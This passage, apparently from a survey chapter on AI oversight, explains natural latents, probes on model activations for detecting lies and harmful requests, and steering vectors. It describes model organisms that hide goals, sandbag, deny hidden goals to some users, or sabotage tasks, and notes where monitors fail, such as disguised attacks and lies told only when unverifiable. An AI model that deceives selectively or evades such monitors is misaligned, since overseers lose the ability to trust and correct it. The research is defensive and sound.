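Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some data but may explain the data with different latent variables. The data have at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the agents agree on how to divide the data into these parts. In oversight, one agent would be a person and the other an AI model.

A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts if they are independent given $\Lambda$:

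$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

When a gas is in equilibrium, an observer who measures one chunk of it learns something about another, well-separated chunk, because if one is hot, the other probably is too. Temperature mediates between the two chunks, meaning that an observer who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about the second chunk by measuring the first.

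A latent variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if each part, by itself, is enough to work it out:

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. Any small patch of the bicycle is enough to tell its colour.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The temperature of a gas qualifies because every chunk of the gas has the same temperature. The colour of a bicycle may not be a natural latent, because patches of the bicycle also share the lighting, so knowing that the bicycle is red doesn't make the patches independent.

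The central theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. For example, suppose a model's variables mediate between two patches of the photograph but leave the bicycle's colour uncertain, red with probability $p$ and blue with probability $1-p$. The patches are independent given those variables, so they would show different colours with probability $2p(1-p)$. But both patches show the same bicycle, so their colours never differ. Therefore $p$ must be 0 or 1, and the model's variables already determine the colour.

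If $\Lambda^H$ is the person's concept and $\Lambda^M$ stands for the model's latent variables, the result is

$$\Lambda^H = g(\Lambda^M)$$

for some function $g$. This is the direction an overseer needs, because $g$ does the job of $T$: it takes what the model has inferred and returns the value of the human concept. The overseer wants to know whether the bicycle is red and can do without everything else the model has worked out about the paint. Nothing in the theorem stops the model from knowing far more than the person. If both agents' latents are natural, the translation also runs the other way, and each is a function of the other.

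A concept must be redundant to be guaranteed a translation. The model might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent variable. $X_1$ counts as a mediator because once it is known, nothing in it is left to depend on $X_2$, and the same holds with the two swapped. A concept that is a function of the model's latents in both cases has to be readable from each part alone. Wentworth and Lorell therefore state that a person whose concept mediates can be sure of a translation if and only if the concept is a natural latent. A concept that fails this condition may still have a translation into a particular model's variables, but there is no guarantee that covers every model.

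A translation in the overseer's direction is guaranteed even if the human concept doesn't mediate, because the proof used mediation only for the model's variables. The bicycle's colour therefore has a guaranteed translation even if it is not a natural latent. If the concept does mediate, that gives us a reason to expect the model to have it as a variable of its own. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator determines it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited room for passing information from one part of the data to its prediction of another would tend to keep only the natural latent.

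### Imperfect translations

Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It measures imperfection by conditional entropy, written $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$, which is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing $X_1$. It is 0 when $X_1$ settles the matter and 1 bit when the answer is still a fair coin toss. The leftover uncertainty in the translation then obeys

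$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the dependence that remains between the parts once $\Lambda$ is known, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after observing only the less informative part.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are $X_1$ and $X_2$, the bias is $\Lambda$, and the median of the first batch is $\Lambda'$.

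The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is exactly 0. The second batch usually has the same median as the first, and the average uncertainty, computed with a short program, is 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 percent of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit.

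The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and tracking the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

How one divides the data also affects the bound. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Treating each roll as a separate part gives a poor bound, because the proven error grows with the number of parts. Splitting the rolls into two halves of 500 should give a much better bound, since either half gives a good estimate of the bias.

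For the coin, a translation that leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty is good, because the doubtful cases are those in which heads and tails are nearly equal and a wrong answer matters little. A low average uncertainty is less reassuring when the concept concerns a rare event. If thefts occurred in one vault scene in a thousand, a model whose variables carried no information about theft would leave only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, since "no theft" is nearly always the right guess. To protect the vault, an overseer would need either a bound far below that or a set of scenes in which thefts are common to apply the theorem to.

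### How far the guarantee reaches

The two agents must assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they can disagree about everything else. This assumption is demanding in the cases that worried Christiano and colleagues. The predictor they describe is valuable because it predicts things people can't, so its probabilities will sometimes be far from a person's.

Nearly equal probabilities may not guarantee a translation either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) raised this problem. In an invented example, a model treats two computer files, each a million random bits long, as unrelated. A person agrees, but gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that one file is a copy of the other. Their predictions are almost identical. But for the person, "whatever the files have in common" is very nearly a natural latent, and it carries about 1,000 bits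 on average. Explaining two unrelated files requires no latent variable, so the model has nothing from which to compute the person's.

The guarantee also depends on what the two parts are. If they are two stretches of video from the SmartVault's camera, and a thief has rigged the camera, both stretches show a diamond. The concept they share is "the camera shows a diamond", which a human simulator can report just as well. A well-hidden theft leaves no trace in either stretch, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. To cover the diamond itself, the parts would have to be something like the physical states of its two halves, each of which reveals where the diamond is, and the person and the model would have to make the same predictions about those states.

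Even where a translation exists, it may be impossible to carry out. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this point about Wentworth's earlier results in a 2023 critique, and it applies to the later theorem too. Entropy measures how much information one variable holds about another, but not how hard that information is to extract. Cryptographers use functions that scramble a message and are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled message still determines the original, so the conditional entropy of the original given the scrambled message is zero. A model that stored "the diamond is in the vault" in such a form would satisfy the theorem, but its overseers would learn nothing. Wentworth fully accepted the objection and said that the encoding of abstractions had become his main focus.

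A translation can also be easy but show nothing about the model. The theorem counts raw input as a latent variable, and anyone can compute a redundant concept from raw input. The guarantee is therefore a looser version of the recovery test, one that allows any function instead of only a small probe. It does not show that the model uses the concept, and the overseers still have to find the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents.

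Another 2023 objection is that redundancy depends on how a system is divided into parts. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Their positions carry redundant information, because either one reveals which side both particles are on. A physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the displacement between them. The redundancy then disappears, because the displacement doesn't reveal the side. Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions over others, and that nobody would choose variables that blend five distant patches of space. Jenner was not persuaded, since the centre of mass of many particles seems a reasonable variable. The 2025 theorem does not settle this dispute, because it assumes that the agents have already agreed on a division.

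The newer theorem does better on a third objection, that the early theorems described only what survives at infinite distance. The gear's rotation is a good concept even though it matters a few feet away and is lost in noise by the next galaxy. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed finite approximations, and the newer theorem's error bounds provide them.

Chan, Lang and Jenner were also troubled that there had been so few experiments on a hypothesis Wentworth called empirical. Wentworth had run some simple checks on small image networks, and answered that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than build a defensible case for it. He has since warned that anyone who tries to apply natural latents directly to large language models is probably very confused about them. For now, the theorem is more useful for predicting which concepts should translate than for translating them.

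### Temperature, theft and deception

Even temperature, which is about as favourable a case as one could find, meets the conditions only approximately. The gas must be near equilibrium, because a room with a fire at one end has no single temperature that could be estimated from every chunk. The chunks must also be large enough to give a precise estimate and far enough apart for chaos to make their details independent.

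"Theft" is a harder case because it depends on who owned the diamond and what they had agreed to. An empty pedestal doesn't establish a theft, since the owner may have moved the diamond, and neither does a diamond in somebody's garage, since they may have bought it. After a well-documented burglary, the police file and the insurer's file might each be enough to establish the theft, and "theft" would then be redundant across the two. If nobody has noticed the theft, there are no such files, and the evidence may exist only in the thief's memory and in a combination of facts, none of which is enough alone. The guarantee of a translation is therefore strongest for thefts that the overseers could have looked up.

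The concepts that make up theft may be more likely to have a translation than theft itself. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductory articles on AI safety, lists property rights among the ideas that might, with luck, be natural abstractions. It considers it plausible that some inputs to human values are natural abstractions, but doubts that any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is one. If "owner" and "consent" each had a translation, overseers could build "theft" from them. But they would need a reliable translation of every ingredient and a rule for combining them in odd cases.

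Whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake depends on what the speaker believed, and the words alone rarely settle that. A competent deceiver also tries to remove any other evidence of the lie, which would reduce redundancy. A habit of deceiving is a better candidate for guaranteed translation than a single deceptive act. Like the bias of a die, it affects many separate occasions, so two large batches of someone's statements might each reveal it. But if the person lies only when nobody can check, the batch that an overseer can verify would look honest.

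A model may still have the concepts of theft and deception, and overseers may be able to find them. Language models learn from text in which people discuss both at length, which may have given them a usable variable for each. Confirming this would require experiments on the models.

### Condensation

A natural latent has to be readable from every part of the data. This suits temperature, but not a concept that bears on only some things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for both kinds of concept. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory using an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks.

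Each notebook carries tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose two answers each contain 10 bits of information and share 4 of them. If each answer has its own notebook, the clerk fetches 20 bits for a visitor who asks both questions. If the 4 shared bits go into a notebook with both tags, and the remaining 6 bits of each answer go into separate notebooks, the clerk still fetches 10 bits for one question but only 16 for both. That is the minimum, because the two answers together contain 16 bits. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation when the clerk fetches the minimum for every combination of questions.

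With two questions, the shared notebook is a natural latent, meaning that either answer reveals its contents and the answers are independent given those contents. With more questions, each group that has something in common can have its own notebook. A notebook on ownership might be used for questions about theft, sale and inheritance, but not for questions about the weather. Eisenstat proved that if two systems of latent variables both come close to perfect condensation, they must approximately correspond to each other.

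Eisenstat's theorem covers more concepts than Wentworth and Lorell's natural latent theorem but requires more of the model. The natural latent theorem only requires the model's variables to explain the dependence between the parts, however untidily. Eisenstat's requires both the person and the model to have organised their knowledge almost as well as possible, and nobody has shown that a trained network does so.

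Sometimes no good condensation exists. An example is three switches where the third is on exactly when the other two differ. Any two determine the third, so the three together contain 2 bits. But no two switches have any information in common, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook, and three separate notebooks take up 3 bits in total.

Demski also finds some of the assumptions artificial, especially the rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Like natural latents, condensation doesn't account for computation. The clerks follow any instructions perfectly, and the score doesn't include the time they need to turn the notebooks into an answer.

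## Detecting falsehood and harm from activations

The theorems about natural latents predict which concepts should have a translation. An overseer who wants to catch a particular model lying still has to find the relevant concept in that model's activations, usually with a probe. Probes take little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway, and they don't rely on the model answering honestly.

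Probes for falsehood rely on the model having one or a few concepts of falsehood that carry over from the training examples to new cases. If the model's concepts were alien, training would still produce a probe, since almost any two sets of examples differ in some way that a classifier can learn. That probe might detect rare phrases instead of falsehood, like the one in the help-desk example, and the overseers might find out only when it failed.

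### Training a probe and reading its scores

Researchers start with texts that they have labelled as honest or lying. They run the model on each text, record the activations at one layer, and often average them over the tokens of the model's reply. Call this average $h_i$ for text $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply. Logistic regression then picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

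$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b)$$

The sum is large when the probe gives a lie a probability near 0 or an honest reply a probability near 1. Training changes only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then choose a threshold, and the probe flags every reply whose $p_i$ exceeds it.

Recall is the share of lies the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest replies it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at the threshold its users picked.

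Thresholds are easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a simple probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and recall fell to 73.2 percent once they corrected it.

How useful a probe is at a given recall and false positive rate depends on how common lies are. Suppose a probe has 94 percent recall and a 3 percent false positive rate, and one reply in a thousand is a lie. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 94 of the 100 lies and about 3,000 honest replies, so 97 percent of its flags are false alarms. The probe could still be useful for choosing which replies to check more closely, or in an audit that asks a model about one suspected secret many times.

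### Which statements count as lies

Training and testing a probe both require examples of lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

Some misleading behaviour is closer to a reflex than to deliberate deception. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications with a bias about nationality that a monitor did not detect. The model may have planned this, or it may only have acquired a habit of describing some applicants more harshly.

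Role-play raises further doubt about whether a model's false statements are lies. One honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had most likely written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

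A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, Gemini was very hard to talk out of this. With the benchmark's characters, a simple request to stop role-playing was almost always enough to end the role-play. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, labeling "I am Qwen" as a lie would be a mistake.

Smith and colleagues considered a broader target, the knowing falsehood, in which a model states something it believes to be false. Nobody then has to establish what the model was trying to achieve, and such statements should be easier to elicit than strategic deception. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built their detectors around this idea. By their definition, a reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false in that context.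 They count a model as believing something if any one of these conditions holds:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a software tool.
- The model nearly always says it in a neutral context, and contradicts it only under some pressure or incentive that its training would lead one to expect to have this effect.
- The model did well on training data that it could not have fitted without learning it.

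Suppose a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells its user that the test passed. By the first criterion this is a knowing falsehood, even if the tool was broken and the test had passed, because the definition concerns what the model believes. Anyone can label it from the transcript alone, so Hollinsworth and colleagues call it contextual. They call a falsehood introspective if labeling it depends on knowing something about the model itself.

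This answers only part of the objection. It is still unclear whether a model in role-play is asserting anything, and pressure that changes a model's answer may have changed its belief too. The third criterion infers a belief from training, but the model might have learned only to produce certain outputs. A model can also mislead people using only true statements, which a detector of knowing falsehoods isn't meant to catch.

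### Lies that the text does not reveal

Anyone who reads the transcript carefully can spot a contextual lie. Probes could help more with introspective lies, but the early results on those were poor.

Researchers train model organisms to have a particular flaw so that they can study it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of these models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. One that was supposed to treat its user as a woman assumed the user was a man in 23 percent of new situations. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. One has the same kind of secret as the model described earlier that denies knowing its user's gender. It writes in its reasoning that the user is female, and it uses feminine word endings when she asks for a French translation.

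The detectors had worked well on models prompted to lie, but most did much worse on the new models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left unflagged. Guessing would score 0.5. The median fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill kind, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?". A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had trained the tested models on examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. They concluded that current detectors could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

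Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so their rankings held up better than their thresholds. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the model got its instructions about the user's gender from a prompt instead of from training. This suggests that training weakened or moved the signal.

Later in 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on models from the same collection. They trained their probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, ranging from short chats to deception games and the work of AI agents. In most families, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the reply to the follow-up can be honest or deceptive. "Yes" is therefore a lie in some transcripts and the truth in others, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word alone. The falsehoods in FIBS are either contextual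 or about facts so well known that any competent model can be assumed to know them. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a concept learned from these falsehoods would carry over to introspective lies.

In the clearest case, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it, so the denial was a lie from that model and true from the other. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the written reasoning, which left nothing in the text to distinguish the lies from the true denials. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5 percent and caught 94 percent of the lies at a 3 percent false positive rate.

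Across eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the median AUROC was 90.8 percent. It was 81 and 83 percent for the two models with a secret about the user's gender, and only 63 percent for one that deliberately underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe, when asked, that it underperforms. Its AUROC rose to 93 percent when the context contained an example of the behaviour.

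The probes also detected lies that researchers had not trained into a model for study. Some models developed in China give false answers to politically sensitive questions. For 90 such questions, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 98 percent on all but the smallest model.

The newer study changed the training data, the probe design and the scoring method, so it is hard to say what made the difference. The hidden-goal tests also kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from reading the written reasoning, and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged. This filtering may have removed some of the hardest cases.

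A simpler method did about as well on the hidden goals. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This had a median AUROC of 91.3 percent on the same eight models. A model may nearly always answer "Yes", but it gives "No" a relatively higher probability after a lie. In these models, then, the concept of an untruthful answer affects the output enough that researchers can detect it with a well-chosen question. The probe had a clearer advantage on some smaller models in another test, where a hint had led the model to abandon an exam answer that it gave ten times out of ten without the hint.

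A model's belief can also depend on whom it is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers at a 2 percent false positive rate. When free users asked about the same goal, it flagged only 2 percent of the denials. One interpretation is that the persona the model adopts with free users doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor who tested only that persona would probably not detect the goal.

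The best of these probes also caught more sabotage by AI agents than language models that read the agents' actions did, at the same low false positive rate, and they cost far less to run.

### One concept of falsehood or several

Hollinsworth and colleagues made FIBS broad because probes trained on narrow data had often failed on new kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. Some pairs targeted a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The same unfinished factual statement followed both instructions in a pair, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction.

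The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choices of layer and facts each explained less than 3 percent. Across ten sets of deceptive conversations, probes trained with a generic pair of instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each set raised it to 0.797. This last figure is an upper bound because the researchers chose those pairs after seeing the results. On one set, in which models contradict known facts under pressure, the generic probe scored 0.374 and a probe trained with instructions about pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained directly on each set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest replies, but probes trained on one kind of deception often missed another.

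In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found the same mixture of success and failure in Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its earlier answer because a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one.

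They did no better in a test where a prompt told the model to be dishonest and the researchers labeled the true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. This failure may not be a fault in the model's concept, since the labels marked something more like uncooperativeness than falsehood. Most people would say a true statement stays true whatever the listener expected, so a probe for falsehood shouldn't flag it.

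A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. Llama therefore has at least one direction that covers them all, though training a probe on narrower examples doesn't find it. It also has directions that work for only one kind or for several. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original model, but only 0.62 after it was further trained into a chat assistant. Developers can therefore change part of a concept's boundary unintentionally.

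Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its weights, $w_A$, with those of a probe trained on the new kind of data, $w_B$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new activations, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. This correlation explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC. The ordinary angle between the two directions explained 56 percent, because it weights all dimensions equally, including thousands in which the activations hardly vary. The correlation is useful for understanding why a probe failed, but calculating it requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so overseers can't use it to anticipate failures on a kind that nobody has thought of.

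The general direction did worse when tested for whether the model uses it. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along it, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas most of the specific directions raised it slightly. A direction that covers every kind of lie may be a blend that helps detect lies but that the model itself does not use.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the part of the activations that does transfer. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with role-playing scenarios that invite deception, and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, the model has traded on inside information. The probe scored 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny having done so, and 0.706 when the model had to report on the trade. The probe scored 0.606 on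 the third dataset, which covers sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose.

They then split the training activations into principal components, the axes along which the activations vary most, and kept the first 100. They picked from these one at a time, each time adding the component that most improved the score on the new set. With 8 to 15 components, a probe trained only on role-play scored nearly as well as one trained on the new set. This shows what is possible, but overseers couldn't use the search on unknown lies because it needs labelled examples from the new set.

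The components with the most weight in the original probe were not the ones that transferred. To see whether the useful ones had anything in common, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts at the two extremes of each component and describe the contrast. The model also rated how likely the contrast was to hold in other situations, without seeing any of the new sets. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and closed 78 percent of the gap between the original probe and the best selection. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed only 25 percent.

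The components that transferred tended to have abstract descriptions, while those that the original probe relied on seemed to reflect details of the role-play scenarios. This suggests that the shared part of "deception" lies in a small set of directions that represent the contrast between honesty and deception abstractly enough to work across settings, and that ordinary training can produce probes that rely on surface details instead. Descriptions in human words help to find these directions, which is modest evidence that the model's concept resembles ours. But the evidence comes from one small model and one source of training data, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses the components as the descriptions suggest. In a related experiment, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) found that probes usually transferred better when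 they were limited to directions that separate honest characters from deceptive ones.

### When "true" and "what the model says" are the same label

Researchers train many probes on cases where the model answers truthfully, because people can easily label those. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that training on such cases does not determine what the probe's score means.

The experiment is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always the same. A probe trained on those trials to read the truth therefore gets exactly the same labels as a probe trained to read the answer, and the two are one probe. With a rival, the labels are opposites, which means that

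$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The human simulator raised the same difficulty, and so did the quirky models' answers to Alice.

One Gemma-2-9B model learned the game through rewards and gave the false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, ranking nearly all of them backwards. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth. The first probe failed because its direction tracked the answer the model gave rather than the truth.

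The labels alone don't determine which of the two a probe will follow. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes, each trained on a different wording of the prompt. Both scored perfectly on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Testing a probe on more truthful examples would not have revealed the difference.

Training on mixed contexts fixed the problem in this game, although the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples. Its task may also have been easy, because the prompt states the bit and the probe could be reading a retained copy of the input. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A stated bit was readable by layer 4, while the inferred one stayed at chance through layer 16 and then became perfectly readable. Poulis and colleagues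 likewise found that truth directions emerge in later layers for reasoning tasks than for plain facts. However, no model in the inferred version lied as consistently as the one trained by reward, so the hardest case, an inferred bit in a model that lies that consistently, remains untested.

Mixed training also does little to show whether the model uses the direction that the probe finds. When Jayabahu pushed the Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 false answers became truthful at the strengths tried. For a monitor, this matters less than the need for labelled lies, which overseers may not have if they have never caught the model lying. FIBS is one attempt to get around this need. Its transcripts include many lies that people can label from the text, in the hope that the same direction will show up when the text doesn't reveal the lie. The tests on hidden goals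 suggest that it often does, at least for beliefs that people also have words for.

### Where harm begins

Whether a chatbot should explain a software vulnerability depends partly on the developer's rules, unlike whether Paris is in Australia. A probe for harmful requests therefore has to match those rules. There is also less hidden information for it to detect, because a person with the right expertise can usually recognise a harmful request by reading it. Developers use these probes mainly to save money, since having a second language model read every conversation is expensive.

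In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts labelled both the attacks and "hard negatives", legitimate questions that look like attacks. For example, a request for instructions for a database attack counts as harmful, while a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 does not. The two share much of their vocabulary, so a probe that had learned only the topic of hacking would flag both.

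The threshold contains a second policy decision. Kramár and colleagues chose the value $\tau$ that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on several sets of requests:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary requests, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging hard negatives. They were chosen so that the probe would almost never interrupt an ordinary user, even if it sometimes flagged a security professional. A developer with other priorities could use the same probe with a different threshold.

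The next table compares the probe they selected for further study with two language models that read the requests and applied a written prompt.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
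| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

On short requests, the probe's boundary is about as close to the experts' as either language model's. The two language models disagree even though they had the same instructions. Flash flags more legitimate questions, while Pro misses more attacks. All three do worse on disguised attacks, and the probe does worst. The probe was not trained on any disguised attacks, so its failure may be due more to missing training examples than to missing concepts in the model whose activations it reads.

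Some errors come from how a probe combines its scores across a text, rather than from the concepts involved. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99 percent of attacks embedded in very long documents, because a few harmful lines hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, missed 3 percent. Sending the 8 percent of requests with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone.

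*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses a written constitution, which defines what counts as harmful, to generate artificial training conversations. A linear probe learns to separate the harmful conversations from the rest. It reads all of the model's layers while the model is still writing its reply.

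The label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful and a harmless conversation may begin with the same innocent question. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of one half during that shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm.

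In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. In earlier tests, the probe and the text classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so the final score combines them. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. It may have learned to detect science that sounds dangerous as well as the category in the constitution.

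A probe like this can work even if the model has no ready-made concept of "harmful under this company's rules". Training can combine the component concepts, such as a pathogen, a working recipe or a request for practical help, provided the model represents them clearly enough. If the rules change, people can relabel the examples and train a new probe, as long as the model also represents the distinctions in the new rules.

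## Steering a model along a human concept

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, for example to make its replies more honest or less flattering. The steering direction has to be one that the model uses, whereas a probe can be useful even if it reads a direction that the model doesn't use. Steering also has to change the intended concept and little else.

### Building and adding a steering vector

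The usual recipe starts with two sets of texts, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

$H^+$ holds the activations from texts with the concept and $H^-$ those from texts without it. The result, $v$, is the steering vector. While the model writes a reply, the researchers replace each activation $h$ at that layer with

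$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens the concept. The model's weights stay the same.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first controlling how honest a reply is and the second how blunt it is. In the researchers' examples, the activations average (4, 3) for honest replies and (2, 2) for dishonest ones. The second numbers differ because the honest replies also happened to be blunter. The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (2, 1). Now suppose the model's current activation is (1, 1), which would produce a lie. The reply becomes truthful once the first number reaches 5, and insulting once the second does.

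| $\alpha$ | Activation after steering | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | Dishonest, polite |
| 1 | (3, 2) | Dishonest, polite |
| 2 | (5, 3) | Honest, polite |
| 4 | (9, 5) | Honest, insulting |

Each unit of $\alpha$ adds two units of honesty and one of bluntness. Researchers who stopped at $\alpha = 2$ would call this an honesty vector and notice nothing wrong. If they had matched their examples for bluntness, the vector would have been (2, 0), which adds only honesty. They could also have set the second number in $v$ to zero, but only if they knew that it stood for bluntness. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, nobody has a full list of the other concepts that the vector might include.

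### Detecting a concept and moving it

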